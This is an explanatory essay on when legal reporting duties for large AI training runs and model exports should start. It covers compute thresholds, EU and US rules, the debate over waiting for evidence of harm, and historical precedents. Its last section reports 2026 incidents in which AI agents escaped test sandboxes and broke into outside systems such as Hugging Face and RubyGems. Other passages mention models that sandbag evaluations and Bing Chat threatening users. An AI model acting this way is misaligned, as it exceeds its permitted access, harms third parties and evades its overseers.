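# When Reporting Duties for Large AI Training Runs and Frontier Model Exports Should Begin

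## What has to be reported, and three meanings of "when"

A reporting duty legally requires someone to give a public authority information, but not to get its permission to proceed. In AI policy, the term mostly covers duties that apply when a company uses an unusually large amount of computation to make a model, or lets people in other countries have or use such a model. The European Union has required notice of the largest models since August 2025, and a California law on the most advanced developers took effect in January 2026. The US Commerce Department proposed a national report on large training runs in 2024. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether such duties should start immediately or wait for evidence of harm or an official list of the technologies that matter. Part of this disagreement is about substance, but part arises because people use "when" to refer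 to different dates.

### Training runs, weights and FLOP

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to whatever a user types or uploads. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's 2026 comparison of AI laws, describes the weights as scaling the signals that pass between a network's artificial neurons, which determines step by step how an input becomes an output. The developer starts with more or less random weights and feeds in text, images and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. Afterwards, anyone who has the weights file and suitable chips can run the model, with or without the developer's consent.

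Developers train models in stages. The first is pretraining, a long stage on broad data. Later stages include fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats these later stages as "enhancements" that come after training proper. Regulators have defined training more broadly. A proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning (Federal Register, 2024). California's law similarly counts total computing power across the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or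 other material modification by the developer, according to the copy at AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In this broader sense, a training run is the whole computation that produces a model.

The unit of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model as

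training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is two operations, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more. (The estimate assumes that every weight is active for every token, and some designs use only a fraction of them.) A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Such figures serve as compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a duty applies: 10^26 in the American texts, 10^25 in the EU's. They are also the usual legal way to pick out a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

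FLOP, a total count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. CSIS describes the state thresholds as operations "per second", which cannot be right, because the statutes count all the operations used in a run. The BIS proposal had a separate threshold for speed, which would have covered any cluster of linked machines with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because real training never reaches the theoretical maximum.

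### How a model reaches people abroad

The most literal kind of export is a transfer of weights, in which the developer copies the file to a data centre in another country or gives it to a foreign customer. The recipient can then run and retrain the model. Open publication puts the same file on a public website, where anyone in any country can download it, and the developer has no practical way to get the copies back. With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A user in another country sends a request through a website or programming interface, and the servers run the model and return only the answer. The developer can monitor the user's behaviour and close the account.

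The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines counts programming interfaces, downloads and cloud services all as ways of placing a model on the EU market. Export law, by contrast, has to distinguish between these routes, and whether remote access is an export at all is disputed. The dispute has been sharpest since June 2026, when the US government used an export control directive to cut non-US citizens off from two models made by Anthropic. US law also counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing crosses a border.

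Renting chips differs from all of these because a company can train its own model on rented chips without obtaining an American one. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, aimed at companies that use American hardware in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The rule also removed entry 4E091, which had covered the weights of advanced models, from the US control list, according to Holland & Knight's law firm alert *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

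### Four duties that are easy to confuse

When a duty to report is based on a run's size, it applies even if there has been no accident or suspicion of one. The BIS proposal would have required a company to notify the bureau by email if it had a run above the threshold under way or planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions about the training, the security around it, who owned and who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. BIS would have treated the answers as confidential, so competitors and the public would not have seen them. The EU's AI Act is slightly more open. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer sends the Commission information showing that its model has met the threshold, and the Commission publishes a list of such models, but outsiders do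 not see the developer's file.

An incident report is due only after something has gone wrong, however big the model. California's law counts only four kinds of event as "critical safety incidents": harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The public gets an annual summary without names, starting in 2027.

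California requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish on their websites a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every developer above the compute threshold must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. Because rivals and hostile governments can read these documents, the law lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. This is the closest California comes to requiring a report on an unreleased model. The state does not specifically require developers to announce a training run.

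A licence requirement obliges the developer to wait while the authority decides, based on whatever the application must contain, whether it may go ahead. Official language does not always show whether a measure is a licence requirement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to new models and, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing or preclearance. A House bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, uses the word "reviews", but what it proposes is close to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, for 30 days with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. A developer could go ahead without them only if the government missed its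 own deadline.

Anthropic's draft federal bill keeps reporting further apart from the power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), companies would routinely publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, but stopping a model would require a federal judge's order.

One rule can also use a report as the price of escaping a licence. The November 2026 chip rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with US headquarters are exempt and must report monthly instead. (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the reporting on the exporter.)

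### Effective date, condition and deadline

"When does the duty begin?" can refer to the effective date, the day on which the law starts to bind anyone. A single law can have several such dates. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

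"When" can also refer to the condition that brings a particular developer under the law. California's definition covers anyone who has begun training a model with the intention of passing the threshold. The BIS proposal applied earlier, once a developer planned such a training run within the next six months. Under the EU's Article 52, the condition is that the model has met the threshold or that "it becomes known that it will be met". The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble, is that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance. They can usually know that a run will pass the threshold before it does.

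The deadline is the time allowed for each report once the condition is met. The EU allows two weeks at most. The BIS proposal set four fixed reporting dates a year, so if a company had decided in late April to start a run on 1 May, the bureau would first have heard of it on 15 July.

These settings are independent of one another. Take an invented developer, Halden, which decides in March 2027 to train a large model. The run starts on 1 September on a cluster that sustains 2 × 10^19 operations per second. At that speed it passes 10^26 FLOP after 58 days, on 29 October, and it ends on 30 December. Halden tests the model over the winter and releases it on 1 May 2028. Here is when the authority would first hear from Halden under three equally imaginary laws:

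| | Law A | Law B | Law C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Condition | Release of a model above 10^26 FLOP | A run above 10^26 FLOP, planned or under way | A run above 10^26 FLOP, planned or under way |
| Deadline | 30 days after release | 14 days after the condition holds | Yearly return, each 31 January, for the previous year |
| First report from Halden | 31 May 2028 | 15 October 2027 | 31 January 2028 |

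Law B takes effect nine months after Law A but produces a report seven and a half months sooner, two weeks before the run reaches the threshold. Law C shares Law A's early start and Law B's early condition, but the authority receives nothing until a month after the run ends. An official who wanted to ask Halden about its security during training would get no help from Law A, even though a legislator could truthfully call Law A the prompt one because it has bound developers since the beginning of 2027.

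### Three rules for starting a duty

There are three proposed rules for when a reporting duty should begin. The simplest is a fixed date, which the legislature or agency writes into the text, as the EU and California did. From that date, anyone who meets the condition must report, regardless of what has happened in the meantime.

Another rule is to begin reporting after documented harm, meaning recorded damage that can be attributed to an AI system. Whoever drafts such a rule has to decide how much harm is enough, what proof is needed that an AI system caused it, and who judges that proof. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a legislature used that threshold, the duty probably would not have begun yet, since Baker Botts wrote in November 2026 that the incident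 reports recently disclosed by leading laboratories showed no widespread deaths and no damage over $1 billion. With a lower threshold, such as one confirmed break-in by an AI system, the duty would already have begun.

The remaining rule, borrowed from export control, is to begin after officials have identified the key technologies. A 2018 US statute requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and then to control them. If reporting worked the same way, nobody would have to report sending a model abroad until that kind of model, or some component or technique behind it, was on an official list. The start would then depend on how fast officials work, unless the law set a deadline.

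All three rules set the effective date but not the condition or the deadline. A duty that takes effect only after documented harm could then require notice of runs that are still being planned. A duty that takes effect on a fixed date next month could require no notice until a model is released. A government could also use different rules for training runs and exports, such as a fixed date for runs and a list for exports.

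## Whether a reporting duty should wait for documented harm

If a reporting duty starts only after documented harm, the harm serves as proof that the reports are worth the burden. Legislators, investors and researchers have argued since 2024 about how much proof to require, mostly under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Most of the debate has been about measures much more burdensome than reporting.

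A proposal to delay reporting duties until harm is documented has to specify which harm, because the evidence varies by risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) find clear evidence that general-purpose models cause harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable output and breaches of privacy. They find that the evidence in mid-2025 was partial but growing for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over an AI system. Governments want reports on very large training runs mainly because of hacking, weapons and loss of control. Making a fake nude image does not require a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so even a thousand documented cases would do little to help a legislator decide whether to require such reports.

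### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, and both sides of the argument over waiting can cite it.

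The wording has changed slightly between editions. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a passage quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, warned that acting early could lead to measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible after a sudden leap in capabilities. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add more serious risks of acting early, namely that policies may do harm and may be hard to remove.

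David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can change it easily but does not know what will need changing. By the time the effects are plain, firms and customers have come to depend on the technology and formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. By that standard a reporting duty is better than a ban, because a government can repeal it without rebuilding an industry.

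But rules can become entrenched too. Agency staff and compliance departments come to depend on a reporting form, and companies plan around its thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices create lasting "path dependencies" and conclude that policymakers should choose carefully while they still have the opportunity. A sceptic can accept this premise and conclude that a badly designed form is worse than none.

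### The case for waiting

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

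Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing law until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser speaking about the Trump administration's priorities, called regulation against AI discrimination a solution in search of a problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which opposes waiting for documented harm, quotes both statements and several others like them. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to acting on estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They consider these estimates meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

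These people do not all want the same thing, but together with the more cautious academics they make a serious argument against early reporting. Part of the argument is that anyone who drafts a reporting form before the harm is understood has to guess what to ask. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that most frontier rules now cover. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give more general reasons for caution. The risks are poorly understood and change fast, many safety practices are new, and specific rules soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. After an accident, by contrast, investigators know which facts would have helped, and a legislature can ask for those.

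The drafter also has to decide who must report. Legislators who don't know what makes a model dangerous fall back on something they can measure, such as training computation. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computation while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a sign that the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling. A threshold written into law may therefore miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and legislators would have to pass another law to change it unless the statute provides an easier way.

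A reporting duty also burdens companies. Casado uses "marginal risk" to mean the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. If that added danger is small or unknown, companies are paying to report on a speculative risk. The expense is harder on newcomers than on established laboratories, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues observe in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies sometimes lobby for regulation because it protects them from competitors. They also warn that broad or vague reporting requirements can backfire by discouraging firms from taking part or by swamping the system with poor data. The agency may not have the staff to sort through that data. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

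The last worry is that reporting duties will expand. Once an authority has a register of large models, it knows exactly whom to license, and the reports themselves may be used as evidence in lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that such expansion happens and can harm the industry. A company that expects licensing to follow registration has a reason to oppose registration, even if registering requires only a one-page form.

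People who argue for waiting have mostly applied the argument to restrictions such as SB 1047. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if the policy is "highly committal". It also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended that companies publish information about their systems and that governments collect reports of harmful events. In September 2025, without waiting for a mass-casualty event, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires both.

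The Trump administration's policy is closer to reacting to events. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told federal agencies to build their capacity to respond to AI incidents. Gailmard and colleagues welcome this as a first step but consider it well short of a reporting system. The president's order of June 2026 kept government access to new models voluntary.

### What waiting costs

If a legislature waits for harm before writing a reporting law, the time needed to write the law adds to the delay. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI capabilities, which improve from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A legislature could avoid this added delay by passing a law in advance whose reporting duty begins once a specified harm occurs, but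 officials would still need time to decide whether a harm qualified.

Some harms are also hard to remedy. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make a pathogen, a reporting duty that begins only after the first attack might help with the next model, but people would still have copies of the dangerous one.

The other objection is that the companies hold much of the evidence. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up in development and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also use internal systems more capable than anything the public can try. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the work to check it, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Dario Amodei, the chief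 executive of Anthropic, who had warned publicly that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. The internal studies behind the warning were not public, so regulators could not judge it.

Proving a particular harm is harder still. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that developers and deployers have over someone who seeks evidence from them in a legal dispute. They hold the model, the data, the internal documents and the system's logs, as well as the expertise, computing power and software tools to analyse them. A victim who obtained the model but not the logs might still be unable to show what it did on the day in question. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, even developers find it difficult to interpret how a model reaches its decisions, and companies often treat their data and methods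 as commercial secrets.

Some of the evidence never gets written down. Casper and colleagues quote a lawyers' guide that warns companies against recording dangers in documents, because an opposing attorney could use them to sway a judge or jury. On this view, an engineer who emails a supervisor about a fault creates a liability. They also cite Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem without publishing an account of what had caused it. Nobody came to harm, so a rule that applied only after harm would not have required an account.

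Casper and colleagues conclude from this that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. A reporting duty that waits for documented harm depends on evidence that people outside the company often cannot gather until the duty begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers to help research into the risks. Some support comes from inside the industry. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs. Two of them are researchers at Google DeepMind, and Noam Kolt did his own work on the paper there. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also make reporting compulsory.

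### How far the circularity argument reaches

The argument is that a lack of evidence is no reason to delay a measure that would produce that evidence. It therefore supports early regulation only to the extent that the regulation would produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between process regulation, which governs how developers work, and substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. Process regulation might make developers register a model or document its risks. In the food industry, requiring nutrition labels is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

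A ban on releasing a model produces hardly any evidence. It may even reduce the evidence available, because nobody can study how the public uses a model it does not have. Someone who favours a ban has to argue that the possible loss is large or cannot be undone. That may be a good argument, but it needs its own support.

It is harder to say whether the need for evidence justifies licences and compulsory testing. A licence application gives the authority useful information, but a report could provide the same information. The need for evidence therefore justifies collecting this information, but not the power to refuse a licence. If a law makes a developer hold back a model for outside testing, the need for evidence justifies the delay only for as long as the testing takes.

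It also supports only some reporting duties. A notice that a company will start a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in March lets the authority know whom to ask, but it contains no evidence of danger. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, only the developer's answers to the follow-up questions could have provided such evidence. Those answers were to stay confidential, so independent researchers would have learned nothing from them directly.

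The premise is also too broad, since some evidence appears without any legal duty. Laboratories publish test results, and outsiders can examine a model after its release. Casper and colleagues respond that voluntary disclosure tends to make the discloser look good. That is plausible, but it shows only that the voluntary record is incomplete. No one yet knows how much better compulsory reports are. Several jurisdictions have introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules since January 2025, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

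Casper and colleagues are too quick about costs, in my judgement the weakest part of their paper.

They describe the downside of registering models above a threshold as some accidental extra paperwork, which they call practically negligible but do not measure. Their own list of fifteen regulatory goals goes well beyond registration and includes independent risk assessments and plans for shutting systems down. They have a better reply to the fear that rules will grow, which is that reports would lead to restrictions only if lawmakers found their contents persuasive. That should reassure voters more than companies, since lawmakers can misread a report.

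A sceptic can still offer a good alternative: requiring only incident reports. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that compulsory reporting at first cover only narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for lesser ones. Such a duty can start at once, imposes little burden while nothing goes wrong, and forces developers to document harm they might otherwise keep quiet about. But it provides no information about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so the case for reports triggered by a training run's size has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

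### Evidence short of harm

Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy has never relied only on observed harm. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. That prediction rests on well-established physics. AI has no comparable theory, and researchers cannot predict from a training plan what a finished model will do. Theoretical models, simulations and comparisons with other industries can show how a disaster might happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to those estimates of likelihood. A plausible mechanism is therefore a fair reason to ask a developer questions, but a poor basis for forbidding a release.

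Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon, before anyone has made a real attempt. According to Bommasani and colleagues, such tests considerably changed the evidence on risk in the nine months after Newsom's veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one comparison. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. None of this was documented harm, so a reporting duty that waited for harm would not have covered these models.

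The tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model may reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score, and that models sometimes underperform during evaluation. A model can also score well yet have faults that appear only in use. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet did about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

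A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Unlike a laboratory test, it shows a real system failing in real conditions, and near misses can accumulate before anyone is hurt. However, they seldom become public. Kolt and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but did not track near misses or anticipated risks. Whether an event counts as a near miss or as harm can also be a matter of opinion, as with the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

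A legislature could use any of these, instead of harm, as the evidence that triggers reporting. For example, reporting could begin once two developers' models pass a set level on a test of hacking skill. But developers would run the tests, at least on unreleased models, so officials would need the developers' results to know whether the duty had begun.

### What silence proves

The absence of documented harm is evidence of safety, as supporters of waiting sometimes argue, but its strength depends on how likely anyone was to notice harm if it had occurred. The figures below are illustrative.

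Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of model poses a serious danger, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 contain the danger and 900 do not. If monitoring reveals the danger 20% of the time, it stays silent in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and in all 900 safe ones. Someone who has heard nothing is therefore in a dangerous world with a probability of 80/980, or about 8.2%. If monitoring works 90% of the time, only 10 dangerous worlds stay silent, and the probability is 10/910, or about 1.1%. In general, with a prior probability *p* and a detection rate *d*,

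probability of danger after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

When monitoring is weak, a year without documented harm barely lowers the estimated probability of danger. Ten such years in a row, each with an independent 20% chance of detection, would lower it to about 1.2%, roughly what good monitoring achieves in one year. Even that assumes the danger stays the same for ten years, but developers replace their models every few months.

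A reporting duty might raise the detection rate, but only if someone reads the reports. If the reports would reveal the danger 90% of the time and the agency properly examines one in five, the overall detection rate is 18%. A year in which no danger is detected then lowers the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 8.4%, so officials learn slightly less than they would under the 20% system. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, treats danger as either present or absent, and starts from a 10% estimate that nobody has measured. Opponents who started at 1% and 40% would still disagree after such a year, though good monitoring would narrow the gap between them in percentage points.

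### A break-even calculation

Whether the reports are worth paying for is a separate matter. Take another illustrative case, in which a duty costs $10 million a year, counting both companies and government, and might avert a loss of $1 billion. It breaks even if

yearly chance of averting the loss = $10 million / $1 billion = 1%.

That 1% is the chance that the loss would happen without the duty and that the duty prevents it. If the loss has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the duty has to prevent one case in five to break even. If the chance is 0.5%, the duty costs more than it saves even if it works perfectly.

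A report prevents a loss only if it contains the warning sign, an official reads and understands it, and somebody acts effectively. If nobody reads the reports, the duty prevents nothing. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of happening, the duty prevents one loss in eight, and the loss must have an 8% chance of occurring each year for the duty to break even.

The size of the loss matters just as much. For a $100 billion disaster, the break-even chance falls to one in 10,000, which is too small for anyone to estimate from experience, so the two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the law. Supporters of early reporting see it as a cheap precaution against an enormous loss, while sceptics object that this method can justify any duty if someone imagines a large enough disaster.

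The $10 million may leave out real harms from reporting, such as start-ups that never form or the damage if a hostile government steals the agency's files on how laboratories protect their weights. But reports can also be useful without averting any harm, because good evidence that a danger is absent lets a government drop rules it does not need. Companies pay for most of the reporting, while, as Bengio and colleagues note, many of the harms from AI would fall on third parties who had no say in building the model. An economist can put a price on a damaged power grid and, more controversially, on a death, but no dollar figure adequately represents a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

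## What past disasters and the AI incidents of 2026 show about waiting

Congress created reporting duties for chemical plants in 1986 and for operators of critical infrastructure in 2022, each time after a disaster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set rules for genetic engineering in 1976, before anyone had been hurt. These cases give some idea of how long waiting delays rules and what burdens early rules impose, though none of the three fields is much like AI.

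### Toxic chemicals after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at a West Virginia plant with the same parent company, Union Carbide, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which President Reagan signed on 17 October 1986. The Act requires companies to notify the authorities immediately of dangerous leaks. It also requires manufacturers to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The first reports were due on 1 July 1988, 43 months after Bhopal, and the EPA published them in June 1989.

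The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the EPA's first set of figures lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value on the day it was published. According to the EPA's figures, releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list from 1988 to 1999 fell by a little under half over that period. But plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and other pollution rules were getting stricter at the same time. When Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with air monitor readings in 2006, the readings did not confirm the large falls companies had reported for lead and nitric acid.

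Like a training-run rule, the inventory requires companies to report when a quantity passes a threshold, even if no accident has occurred. However, a tonne of lead dust is harmful in itself, while 10^26 FLOP is at most a rough sign that a model may be dangerous. The inventory also put pressure on companies because neighbours, journalists and investors could see the figures. The 2024 BIS proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential, so these groups could not have used them.

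After Bhopal, Congress had a working model to copy, because New Jersey had passed a right-to-know law in 1983.

### Cyberattacks after Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the pipeline that carried nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel, because criminals had locked some of its computers and demanded a ransom. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipeline security, ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to create a reporting duty for all critical infrastructure, but it left the details to a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write.

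According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for May 2026. A lapse in its parent department's funding forced it to postpone public meetings until June. It also missed a September target, and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. Five and a half years after the attack, the general duty had not produced any compulsory reports.

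Part of the reason is the rule's breadth. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many commenters asked for lighter burdens, clearer definitions and a better fit with other reporting rules. A duty limited to frontier AI developers should be quicker to write because it would cover far fewer companies, although those companies could also dispute its definitions.

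The pipeline order is the more useful comparison for AI. The same attack led to one duty within three weeks and another that was still unfinished after five years. The main difference was that the agency behind the faster one already had the power to act.

### Genetic engineering before any harm

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safeguards. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment and required stronger containment for others that looked riskier.

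The NIH then arranged experiments to test that fear, including one on whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could infect mice. The results were reassuring, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most routine experiments were exempt or needed only a notice to a local committee.

Of the three cases, this one best supports acting early, because it shows that precautionary rules don't have to be permanent. But the NIH could rewrite its guidelines without asking Congress, and it could enforce them by threatening to withdraw grants. AI companies pay for their own research, so a government would normally need a statute to bind them, and statutes are harder to loosen. The NIH was also testing a danger that stayed much the same from year to year, whereas a reassuring test on one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor.

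The guidelines also went beyond reporting, and some scientists thought they were a waste. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret raising the alarm. The lack of accidents since then doesn't show whether the guidelines were needed, because we would expect it if they worked or if they were unnecessary.

### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own) repeatedly got into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing or training them. The table lists six cases. The lag is the time from the event to the day an authority, the victim or the public first learned whose models were responsible, which can be long after the victim noticed an attack.

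| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Others told | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Unclear | Early September | 3 to 4 months |
| Google test | May | By September | September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a library of shared software | 11 May | By 11 September | 11 September | 123 days |
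| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 to 10 days |

The dates for Anthropic come from an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026. The dates of the attack on Hugging Face and of OpenAI's discovery of its own role come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

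The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the company noticed it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The people who run RubyGems noticed the attack on their service in May but did not know who was behind it. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers at a non-profit, the Nightingale Collective, identified the source and published their findings on 11 September, and that OpenAI confirmed them the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* adds that the researchers had heard from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI never told them it was responsible.

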